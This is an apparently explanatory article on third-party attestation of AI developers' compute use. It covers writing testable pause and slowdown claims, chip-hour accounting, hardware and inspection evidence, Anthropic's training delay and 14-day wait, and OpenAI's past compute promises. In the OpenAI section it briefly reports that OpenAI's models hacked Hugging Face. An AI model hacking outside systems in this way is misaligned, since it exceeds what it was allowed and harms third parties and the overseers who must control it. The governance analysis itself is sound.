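# Third-party attestation of how an AI developer's compute clusters are used

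## What it means to attest how compute is used

In third-party attestation of compute use, someone from outside an AI company examines how the company has used its computer chips and signs a conclusion on whether the company's own account of that use is correct. "Compute" is the field's word for computing power. Attestation matters mostly for promises to hold back, such as a pause or slowdown in training. Almost no outsider can enter the buildings that house the chips, and so far the public has had to take a company's claims to have paused or slowed down on trust.

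WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January. A critical newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see the day the run starts. It still accepted that something had moved, because Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in the filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That disclosure is some evidence of a delay, but not of how the chips were used in the meantime.

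Suppose a developer with 100,000 AI chips pledges not to use them for any pretraining run above 10^25 FLOP for 42 days (pretraining and FLOP are explained below). The chips would keep serving customers and running smaller experiments, much as Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued through its delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A visitor could mostly verify a full shutdown in an afternoon by checking power draw and cooling, but for this pledge the outside party has to find out what kind of work the chips were doing.

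### Clusters, chip-hours and the work that fills them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and training means adjusting them. Training a large model on one chip would take centuries, so developers connect thousands of chips into a cluster, a group networked closely enough to work on a single job. When an engineer submits a job that needs, say, 8,000 chips, it waits in a queue until a program called the job scheduler assigns them. The scheduler also records who ran what, where and for how long, and these records are the closest thing to a full account of how the cluster was used.

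Accounts of cluster use rely on two units, the chip-hour and the FLOP. A chip-hour is one chip available or working for one hour, so 100,000 chips supply 100.8 million chip-hours in 42 days. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The total FLOP of a training run measures how much computation it took, regardless of how many chips shared the work. The chip's speed is used to convert between the two units. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second (an assumed round figure), a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. The whole cluster could finish it in just under three days, so the run that the developer has promised not to do would fit into the 42 days many times over.

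Chip-hours go to a few kinds of work, which affect a model differently. Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model's weights start as random numbers. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, then the training software calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of fragments gives the model its basic abilities. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a pretrained model, using a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, to give it a specialism or a manner of answering.

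Reinforcement-learning training uses the model's own attempts at a task, such as a programming problem. Each attempt is called a rollout. A test or another model scores the rollouts, and an update to the weights makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, which doesn't change the weights. Every chat with a customer is inference, and so is every rollout. This complicates attestation, because a reinforcement-learning job can use a good part of its chip-hours on the same type of computation as customer service. The invented pledge forbids only large pretraining runs, so the attestor avoids some of this difficulty, but a developer could still label a forbidden run as something else.

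### What the signature covers, and what it leaves to others

People use "audit", "evaluation" and "attestation" loosely in AI, and the same organisation may do several of these jobs, so it helps to distinguish them by what the outsider concludes. An attestation of compute use concerns how a stock of chips was used in the past. For the invented developer, the conclusion would be roughly that no pretraining run above 10^25 FLOP took place on a listed set of clusters between two given dates. It would not cover whether the developer's models are safe.

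Model evaluation is separate from attesting how compute is used. An evaluator gives a finished or nearly finished model tasks and measures what it can do, or what it tends to do when nobody has told it how to behave. This requires access to the model but not to scheduler logs. Whether a developer kept a pause on training also doesn't establish whether its models are dangerous, since it may have kept the pause and still have a dangerous model from before it, or broken the pause and produced only a weak model.

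An audit of a safety programme covers procedures and arguments. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a review similar to such an audit. Its staff read a section of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February 2026 and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, they criticised a staff survey on model use for its small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing. This work is demanding and useful to the public, but even an entirely favourable review would not establish which jobs ran on which chips in a given month.

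The name "hardware attestation" causes the most confusion. It refers to a feature of some chips, which produce cryptographically signed messages about their own identity, configuration or software. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting that the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, reports that such messages can prove that nobody has tampered with the code on a chip and that the expected model is loaded. The proof depends on trusting the chip's designer and manufacturer and their handling of the secret keys. Protection against physical attack is limited, and current versions are mostly impractical for large-scale training or for the biggest models. An attestor could use such messages as evidence where they exist, but they would not show what the chips that sent no message were doing, and a person has to answer for that.

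### The developer, the attestor and the reader

Attestation involves three parties. The developer makes the claim and holds the records. The attestor examines the records and signs. The reader relies on the signature, usually without seeing any of the evidence.

Research on treaties usually uses two roles. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a study of how states could check AI agreements, describes a Prover, who tries to show that it is keeping to the rules, and a Verifier, who examines all the available information and draws conclusions. Third-party attestation splits the Verifier's work between the attestor and the reader of the attestation. This split makes the arrangement acceptable to a company, because the company can show an attestor, under a confidentiality agreement, information it would never show a competitor. It also makes the reader's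 conclusions vulnerable to any weakness in the attestor's competence or independence.

How much that matters depends on who is reading. A rival company wants to know whether it can slow down too without losing its position, since, as *AViD Workshop 2026* notes, competitive pressure makes slowing down alone unattractive. It will probably worry about evasions, such as a rented cluster missing from the list or a definition of "pretraining" that leaves out some relevant training. If both companies answer to the same courts and regulators, a false statement has consequences, and a careful attestor with a reputation to lose may be enough.

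A rival state has to assume that the developer's own government might be helping to hide the run and might also have power over the attestor. Participants at the May workshop thought that signed messages from hardware inside a data centre would probably not suffice on their own against an opponent that controls the data centre and has a nation's resources. They thought physical measurements from outside would be harder to manipulate in some respects. States have satellites and spies, which companies lack, but Harack and colleagues regard these as of limited use for learning what computations run inside a rival's data centres. They also describe a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which a state may see the openness that would demonstrate its compliance as a threat to its security.

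This difference between readers partly explains a disagreement in the literature. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, lists the amount of compute and its allocation to training or inference among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, and could do so only after five years of serious effort. But they deliberately assume hard conditions, including secret military uses and training that a state can spread over many small sites with little loss. The Board's methods include audits by people, which need some access and trust, and the Board concedes that verification between geopolitical rivals would first require hardware and software that are better at detecting tampering. The readers of the 42-day pledge are more likely to be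 competitors, investors and regulators at home, so the Board's more hopeful estimate seems the relevant one.

### From counting chips to sitting in the office

In 2020, before the current argument over pauses, Miles Brundage and co-authors were already writing about mechanisms for making claims about AI checkable. Compute became central in 2023, when Yonadav Shavit published a framework for monitoring large training runs and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty to cap compute worldwide. Compute was a practical focus because anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects that can be counted, and few companies make or own the best ones. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

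By 2025 researchers were working out how to do the checking. The Board listed human audits, software that leaves hard-to-falsify audit trails, hardware mechanisms, and whistleblower protection. Harack and colleagues were most hopeful about hardware. In one of their schemes, devices in the network would record cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix a piece of data without revealing it, and a neutral data centre would later check the data against the rules. They thought a concentrated effort might produce devices of this general kind in as little as several months, while new features on the AI chips themselves would take years. They considered inspectors and other human-based schemes quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement alone.

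In 2026 companies started with people, the component that the treaty researchers trusted least. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. He called this the key step for making commitments to slow down verifiable, and pointed to bank supervision, where regulators sometimes sit among the staff. In November Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Starting with people makes some sense, because the treaty researchers had hostile states in mind and the technical alternative was not ready. In May the workshop's organisers still listed evidence for how much computation a training run had used as a direction for future research.

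### No published example so far

As of early December 2026, no outside party appears to have published an attestation of how a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) used its clusters. One could exist under a confidentiality agreement, but it would not help readers who have never seen it.

The closest example is a study of Anthropic that METR released on 5 November. METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October with access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and staff for interviews, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that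 the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It also gives the months in which three unreleased models finished training, the last of them in September and October.

Outsiders have seen part of a frontier developer's training calendar and published some of what they saw, which is more than the complaint about invisible dates would suggest. This still falls well short of an attestation, which would account for each job on a listed set of clusters between two dates. A finding about the growth of training compute doesn't do that, and a single extra run of 10^25 FLOP could leave the trend almost unchanged.

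Readers also cannot check METR's work. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, which left the public more dependent on METR's judgement than METR thought ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make checking harder. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. An attestor of the 42-day pledge would face the same objection, though probably in a milder form, because a yes-or-no answer about one kind of run reveals less than an analysis of why a company's research is accelerating.

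Attestation starts with a claim precise enough that it could be false. The attestor counts the chips and the hours they could have run, compares the scheduler logs and utilization records with that count, and uses power and chip readings to distinguish training from inference. Inference that helps build the next model requires a separate decision about how to classify it. The attestor then checks whether the records are true, and the last step is a signed report. In practice, the two sides must agree on the attestor and their access before this work begins, but how much access is enough depends on what the evidence has to prove.

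## Writing a claim that can be tested

If a company says it has "slowed down training", nobody can prove it wrong, because the phrase leaves open which training, on which chips and compared with what. An attestor needs a statement that the cluster records could show to be false. The developer and the attestor also have to agree on the wording before the period it covers starts, since a developer that drafts the claim afterwards can fit it to whatever it did.

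### What the wording has to fix

The claim needs to list the sites, clusters and rented capacity it covers. For a large developer this list is long. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal figures from Anthropic's prospectus. The company has agreed to buy $111 billion of computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, and to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller providers. A claim about "our clusters" would not make clear whether it covers all of these.

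The claim needs to give an exact start and end for the period, because the hypothetical developer's cluster could do a third of a 10^25 FLOP run in a single day. If the claim is about a share of chip-hours, it also needs to state whether the share applies every day or only on average. For example, if non-training work has to make up at least 70 percent of chip-hours only on average over 42 days, a developer could in principle use the whole cluster for training on twelve of those days.

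The kind of workload is probably the hardest part of the claim to test. A claim can describe a workload by its computation, such as "jobs that update a model's weights", or by its purpose, such as "safety research" or "work on the next model". Logs and chip readings can give evidence of the computation, but the same computation can serve several purposes. To establish the purpose, the attestor has to read code and documents and talk to staff, and may still have to make a judgement.

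The choice of unit can also decide whether a claim is true. Suppose a developer has 70,000 older chips and 30,000 newer ones that are three times as fast, and serves customers on all the older ones. Customers then get 70 percent of the chip-hours but only 44 percent of the computing capacity.

A claim that lets "small-scale research" continue needs a threshold, or the developer can decide what counts as small. Exemptions, such as one for safety work, need a written definition and preferably a maximum size. Someone other than the developer also needs to rule on doubtful cases, such as whether training an existing model on another few trillion words of general text counts as pretraining or fine-tuning. A developer that decided these cases itself could classify prohibited work as permitted, and the attestor would be certifying compliance based on those classifications.

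### Showing that something happened, and showing that nothing did

The invented developer might claim that at least 70 percent of its 100.8 million chip-hours served customers and, separately, that none were used for training.

To confirm the 70 percent claim, the attestor needs good evidence that about 70.6 million chip-hours went to serving customers, but doesn't need to know how the other 30.2 million were used. Serving customers leaves traces outside the cluster, such as bills, payments and the customers' own records, so the attestor doesn't depend entirely on the developer's logs. The claim can also hold despite some errors in the developer's records. If the records put the share at 80 percent, and the attestor samples those chip-hours and finds that one in twenty was used for something else, the share falls to 76 percent and the claim is still true.

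The claim that no training took place is false if even one engineer briefly fine-tuned a small model on eight chips. To certify it, the attestor has to account for every chip-hour, and evidence that some hours went to serving customers doesn't show how the rest were used. A company whose researchers are still working could hardly make this claim honestly.

A threshold makes the negative claim more manageable. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 6.9 percent of the total, so a smaller unexplained remainder could not contain one. The attestor should aim for a remainder well below that figure, because chips running twice as fast would need only half the hours. The developer could also have hidden the run among the explained hours.

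The positive claim is easier to certify partly because it rules out less. The 30.2 million chip-hours that the attestor never examined would be enough for four training runs of 10^25 FLOP. The claim still requires a complete count of the chips, because a share depends on the total. If the developer left 10,000 rented chips off the list and trained on them throughout, the true share for customers would be under 64 percent. Stating an absolute amount, such as 70 million chip-hours for customers, would avoid this problem, but readers would not learn how much other computing the developer did.

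### Floors for customers and for published research

The most developed policy built on positive claims like these is in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. The paper suggests that the US government require frontier companies to use at least a set share of their compute, for example 70 percent, for external inference, meaning inference for customers outside the company. Another minimum share, for example 25 percent, would go to safety research that the company publishes or be donated to outside safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

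Auditors with extensive internal access, much like privileged employees, would check the shares. The government would also measure the capabilities of the companies' models as they advanced, including unreleased ones, and adjust the floors accordingly. The group thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify the shares, but it would still prefer auditors.

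The publishing rule avoids the need to judge a project's purpose. The group expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since most projects mix the two, so the auditor would instead check whether the company had published the work. By default, the company would have to release all code and results, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditor to approve further omissions, and the auditor would see the full records. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay for all of the work, while its competitors would benefit from the published results.

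AI Futures Project acknowledges that, under this rule, a company may keep its best production code out of work that it has to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real models. It therefore suggests starting at about 5 percent, a share small enough that using all of it for capabilities would do little harm, and raising the floor once the arrangement seems to work.

The floor for external inference has a different loophole. A customer could use the model to produce training data and send it back to the company, or the company could train on its records of customers' conversations. The group's best guess is that companies should agree not to train on either kind of data and let the auditors check this too.

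In the invented cluster, an attestor who had certified both floors could almost sign the negative claim without examining the remaining 5 percent. That 5 percent is about 5 million chip-hours, or 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the assumed speed, which is a little below the threshold for the forbidden run. But chips about 40 percent faster could complete the run within that 5 percent, and a developer willing to publish its work could also place the run inside the safety share.

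The same proposal includes a floor of 100 percent as a simple pause. Any chip that wasn't serving customers would have to stand idle, so frontier training would be impossible. The group regards this as a stopgap and concedes that companies might generate data for later use and that their staff could keep making inference more efficient. Despite its positive wording, this floor is about as hard for an attestor to certify as a ban on training, because one stray job would violate it. A workable version would probably need exemptions for testing and repairs, with a limit on their total size.

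Two other options in the proposal depend less on counting chip-hours. One would bar companies from using recent models in AI research, perhaps any that finished training less than nine months before. The other would cap the risk a company may create, as judged by outside assessors. The group considers the risk cap the best regime if the government carries it out well, but notes that corruption is easier to catch under compute floors because they are more clear-cut.

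### Anthropic's delay, rewritten

Anthropic has described the delay to its next model twice, in slightly different terms. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, listed the delay among the risks to investors. According to the wording quoted by Tech Trenches, the company made the decision "recently" and the delay was to last "for more than a month". The stated reason was to protect the model's weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* called this a halt, though the filing it describes refers to delaying pretraining.

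Amodei was a little more specific in an essay of 30 November, which put the delay at "at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym's 2026 forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei also added better alignment to the reasons and denied that any safety or security incident had led to the decision.

As a testable claim, this might read: "Anthropic did not begin pretraining its next frontier base model, on any cluster it owns or rents, before 1 January 2027." This is clearer than either original but still leaves much open. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research and development continues, and without a figure in FLOP, nobody can tell a large experiment from the next model. A developer could pretrain a model a fifth of the planned size and call it research.

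The claim also needs to define carefully which clusters it covers, because Anthropic is changing where it works. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments. An attestor working from an older list of clusters could miss the machines that will be used to train the next model.

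The word "delay" contains two claims: that the company had meant to start the run in November, and that the run did not start before January. Cluster records can help show only the second. To support the first, the attestor would need planning documents or chip reservations from before the decision to delay. The published dates are also imprecise. Any delay between six and thirteen weeks is compatible with "from November to January", and if it was exactly six weeks, the original start date was 20 November or later.

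A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was a meaningful pause, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to their later training, as it would have done anyway. METR's dates are compatible with this, since the last of the three unreleased models it described finished training in September and October, but they don't prove it. Even a perfect attestation that no pretraining took place wouldn't answer the question, because the logs would look the same whether Anthropic had given up planned pretraining or was in an ordinary gap between runs.

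The end of the delay is also undefined. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on safety and security by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic itself decides what is satisfactory. An attestor could certify that the run had not begun by a given date, but could certify that Anthropic had met its own conditions for starting the run only if the company had written them down beforehand.

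### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's other promise is an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier", before the company uses it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Mynavi News adds that Anthropic may use the model for security and safety research during the wait, once it has judged the model safe for internal use. The wait is meant to prevent a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days, and has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own.

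A testable version of the promise would be: "For 14 days after training ended on a named model, nobody used it for research intended to make later models more capable." The 14-day period is exact, but most of the other terms are not. It is unclear who decides that a model advances the frontier, and training could end with the last change to the weights or at some earlier milestone. A version saved a week before the end may be nearly as useful as the finished model, and the promise as reported doesn't clearly cover it.

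Counting chip-hours helps little with this promise. A model running on a tiny fraction of a cluster can give a few researchers a lot of help, so the attestor would need records of who used the model and for what. Much of the relevant work could pass as safety research, since a better method of testing a model's behaviour may help to train a more capable one. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides where to draw the line between the two. The essay suggests that an outside evaluator could judge this, but according to the newsletter there is no mention of anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of the jobs that used the new model.

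AI Futures Project faced the same difficulty with its nine-month version. It thinks auditors could learn, with some practice, to judge whether a model's activity counts as AI research. It would ideally exempt safety work, but advises dropping that exemption if it makes the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

The 14-day promise may still matter more than the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, compared them using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model underestimates this slightly. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it while AI increasingly automates its own development, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all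 white-collar work by about four. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but if the ranking is right, cluster records can do less to confirm the more valuable promise. It would therefore be a mistake to choose commitments only for how easily an attestor can check them.

### Two promises by OpenAI

OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to NDTV. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks and applied to deployment-focused reinforcement-learning training of the latest models (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI's largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

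The hold on the single large run is easier to turn into a claim: "This run, as described in the training plan, did not start before 28 August." The two-week pause would become something like "no reinforcement-learning job updated the weights of the listed models for deployment between these two dates". "Deployment-focused" again describes a job's purpose. A reinforcement-learning job for research can involve the same computation and even the same model, so an attestor would need to know how OpenAI distinguished the two. The claim would also have to cover rollouts, because if the company kept producing and scoring them and only postponed the weight updates, it might lose less than two weeks of progress.

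An older promise by OpenAI shows that a positive claim with a percentage can still be nearly untestable. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to this share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

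The wording would have made the dispute hard to settle even with full access to the logs. "Secured to date" might mean only chips already running in July 2023, or also chips on order. The promise could have required a fifth of that compute in each of the four years, or a fixed total over the whole period that the company could leave until the end. On the second reading, nobody could have called the promise broken before 2027. Because the 20 percent referred to what OpenAI had in 2023, the promised amount would also have become a smaller share of its computing as it bought more chips. A claim that an attestor could test would have specified the number of chip-hours for each quarter, the type of chip, and the projects that counted.

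### What Anthropic offers in answer to doubts about its dates

The complaint that no outsider can audit Anthropic's calendar appears correct from the published evidence. The legal risk of publishing a false prospectus is some reassurance, but the words "recently" and "more than a month" commit the company to very little. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected an employee to blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. That might well happen, but the public can't infer much from the absence of a whistleblower so far.

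Anthropic's main answer is its embedded evaluators. Under the law Amodei proposes, such evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and verify that they work as described. An embedded evaluator could look up the run's original start date in the planning documents and see whether the run had started. METR's study doesn't provide this check because its researchers' stay ended on 29 October, before the month in which the run was due to begin.

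There is also some doubt about how much the evaluators can see. thezvi writes that the companies are doing good things by letting evaluators in but, partly to protect their intellectual property, are not giving them the full employee-like access they promised. thezvi also quotes Amodei warning against relying on big technology companies to regulate themselves without other checks. The most useful next step would be for Anthropic to ask one of its evaluators to sign a short statement giving the planned date, the actual date and the clusters examined, which would be fairly easy.

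### The claim about the 42 days

The invented developer's pledge can now take its final form:

> During the 42 days from the stated start time, no pretraining run used more than 10^25 FLOP on the 100,000 AI chips listed in the annex.

The annex lists each cluster and its number of chips. Pretraining counts even when it starts from an earlier model's weights, so the developer can't continue training an old model on broad, general data and call it fine-tuning. Jobs that pass weights from one to the next count as one run, so the developer can't get under the threshold by splitting a long run. Only computation inside the 42 days counts, because the attestor has no records for other days. No purpose exempts a run, including safety research. The attestor decides doubtful cases and lists them in the report with their chip-hours.

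The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is the one above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It makes the claim testable, but the developer may still serve customers, fine-tune models and run reinforcement-learning training of any size. The developer could even spend the whole period on pretraining, because the available chip-hours are enough for fourteen runs just below the threshold. Limiting the total amount of training would require a different claim.

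The pledge also covers only the listed chips. If the developer rents a second cluster and carries out the forbidden run there, the claim as written is still true. Readers will therefore want the attestor to establish whether the developer has any chips beyond these 100,000.

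## Counting the chips and the hours they could have worked

A chip can do only a limited amount of computing in an hour, so an attestor who knows how many chips the developer has can calculate the most computing it could have done in a given period. Compute accounting starts from that maximum and subtracts all the computing the developer can explain. If the remainder is too small to contain the forbidden run, either the run didn't happen, or the developer hid it in the hours it explained or on chips missing from the count.

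The attestor begins by listing every chip in the perimeter, meaning the sites, clusters and rented capacity that the attestation covers. Multiplying the chips by the hours in the period gives the chip-hours available. The attestor then subtracts the time when chips were broken or switched off, and the chip-hours of every declared use:

unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − documented downtime − declared uses

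The invented developer's accounts might look like this. Only the total follows from the pledge, and the other figures are made up for illustration.

| Item | Million chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 1,008 hours) | 100.8 | 100% |
| Documented downtime | 5.0 | 5.0% |
| Serving customers | 71.0 | 70.4% |
| Reinforcement-learning training and fine-tuning | 12.8 | 12.7% |
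| Smaller experiments | 10.0 | 9.9% |
| Unexplained | 2.0 | 2.0% |

At the assumed speed of 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, the 2.0 million unexplained chip-hours could supply about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is less than a third of the compute for the forbidden run, which would take about 6.9 million chip-hours.

Downtime needs as much checking as the declared uses, because the 5.0 million chip-hours of downtime is nearly three quarters of a forbidden run. If repair tickets and power readings supported only 3.0 million of it, the other 2.0 million would go back into the remainder and double it. Claims that chips were switched on but idle need the same checking.

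How the remainder is spread across chips and days matters as well as its size. Two million chip-hours could mean that every chip's use was unexplained for 29 minutes a day, which looks like ordinary gaps between jobs, or that 2,000 chips were unexplained for the entire 42 days, which looks much more like a separate project. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that a verifier with an ambiguous finding should first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious area more closely. They compare this with nuclear inspections, where an unresolved discrepancy can lead to a slow and costly recount of a facility's material.

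### Evidence for the number of chips

The attestor can start with the developer's asset list but also needs records that other people made, because a developer that wanted to hide chips would leave them off its list.

Purchase and lease contracts show how many chips the developer ordered, and the sellers can confirm to the attestor how many they delivered. These numbers won't match the asset list exactly, because some chips will still be in boxes and others will be out for repair, but the developer should be able to explain the difference. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits and information from suppliers as supplements, because a determined cheat could forge documents. They add that forgery is harder where employees can safely report it.

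Inspectors can check the paperwork against the hardware by visiting sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech system in which inspectors use unique chip identifiers to check that a random sample of the registered chips is present. Cameras and monitored entrances make it difficult to move chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could set up such counting in less than a year, given enough political will. A company attestor could use a simpler version.

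The attestor should look in the building for a random sample of the listed serial numbers, to detect chips that have gone elsewhere, and check a random sample of the chips in the building against the list, to detect any the developer left out. Fairly small samples are enough, because the forbidden run would need about 6,900 chips working for the whole 42 days. If that many unlisted chips were mixed in with the 100,000 listed ones, a random sample of 60 would have about a 98 percent chance of including at least one.

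That calculation assumes the attestor can reach every chip in the building. No sample, however large, would include chips in a locked room. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the facility's design, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

Electricity bills are useful mainly for catching large lies. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts under full load. The listed chips could then draw at most 150 megawatts, and if the site regularly drew 200, the developer would have to explain the excess. But 6,900 extra chips would add only about 10 megawatts, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation in customer demand. Meters on the equipment that supplies power to each server would be more precise, and Baker and colleagues propose them for counting active chip-hours. Somebody would have to install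 them before the period began and protect them from tampering.

### Rented, new and broken chips

For rented capacity, the attestor can usually rely on invoices. Baker and colleagues note that chip-hours are the industry's standard billing unit, so the cloud company has already counted them for its own purposes. The attestor should get the figures directly from the cloud company and ask for the capacity reserved as well as the capacity used. Cloud companies may be willing to help. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that these companies may themselves want to show which models customers trained on their chips, as evidence that nobody used the chips for an unreported large run.

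The attestor has to add up the remainders from all the providers. Suppose the developer rented 25,000 chips from each of four providers. Each provider could check its own chips, find 1.8 million unexplained chip-hours and truthfully report that this was too little for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Together, the four remainders would come to 7.2 million chip-hours, which is enough. Scher and Thiergart warn about such splitting, because advances in distributed training make it easier for separate data centres to work on one model. Providers also offer different kinds of chips, so the attestor has to convert each remainder to FLOP at that chip's speed before adding them.

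Chips that arrive during the period count from the hour when they could first do work. If the developer installed 8,000 more chips 14 days before the period ended, they would add 2.7 million chip-hours, which is more than the remainder in the table. The pledge covers the 100,000 chips in the annex, so on a strict reading the new ones would be exempt. Ideally, the annex would also include any chip added to a listed cluster.

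The attestor counts a failed chip's hours until it fails and its replacement's hours from when it is installed. The attestor also needs to know where the failed chip went. If 1,000 chips that the developer recorded as broken were working at another site for 30 days, they would supply 720,000 chip-hours. Serial numbers on the manufacturer's return records would help rule this out.

### Using the count to show that something didn't happen

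Baker and colleagues use compute accounting to show that known clusters did no large undeclared work. The argument holds only if the declarations are accurate, which the attestor has to check by other means, such as re-running parts of the declared jobs.

One way to cheat would be to exaggerate how long a genuine job took. An experiment of 10^24 FLOP needs about 0.7 million chip-hours at the assumed speed. If the developer recorded 1.4 million, the experiment would still be real and its results would still be correct, but half of the recorded hours would be free for something else. To prevent this, one version of Baker and colleagues' method calculates how many hours the job should have needed:

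chip-hours accounted for = operations in the declared job ÷ (chip's peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization here means the share of a chip's peak speed used for operations the job requires. Assuming high utilization credits the developer with fewer hours, so any padded hours remain unaccounted for. According to Baker and colleagues, training commonly reaches about 50 percent, but utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the work and the hardware.

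This can be very unfair to an honest developer. Suppose all the declared jobs ran at 40 percent utilization and the attestor assumed 50. The formula would then account for only four fifths of the 93.8 million declared chip-hours, leaving another 18.8 million unexplained. That is enough for 2.7 forbidden runs, although the developer's software was merely inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest using a utilization that is achievable in practice, and even helping the developer to reach it, but an attestor seems unlikely to reorganise a company's software for a 42-day pledge. It is probably more practical to accept the recorded hours provisionally and test them against logs and chip readings, though the 2 percent remainder is then only as reliable as those tests.

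Counting operations instead of hours leads to a related difficulty. Chips often repeat calculations during training because this takes less memory than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP in which the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. A developer could claim that the extra operations were repeated calculations when it had used them for something forbidden.

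The threshold's meaning also depends on whether repeated calculations count. A run with 8 × 10^24 useful FLOP might involve 1.2 × 10^25 in total, so it could be permitted or forbidden depending on which figure is used. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in such accounting create loopholes in threshold-based rules. The annex to the pledge should state that only useful operations count, as the arithmetic here assumes.

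Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to exclude some hours without knowing what the chips did. If a group of, say, 128 chips has too slow a connection to chips outside the group to share a large training job, none of the group's hours could have gone to such a job. This would help only if the developer had already divided its cluster into such groups. Better methods of distributed training could also let groups share a job despite the slow connections.

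New hardware could do much of the accounting automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that issues verifiable receipts for the chip's work. To show that it had trained no model above a threshold, a developer would combine the receipts to demonstrate that no job contributed to such a model and that all the jobs together added up to the full capacity of the data centres. The second processor could also confirm that a chip had been idle. The second part of the series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), sketches how to count FLOP when many chips share a job.

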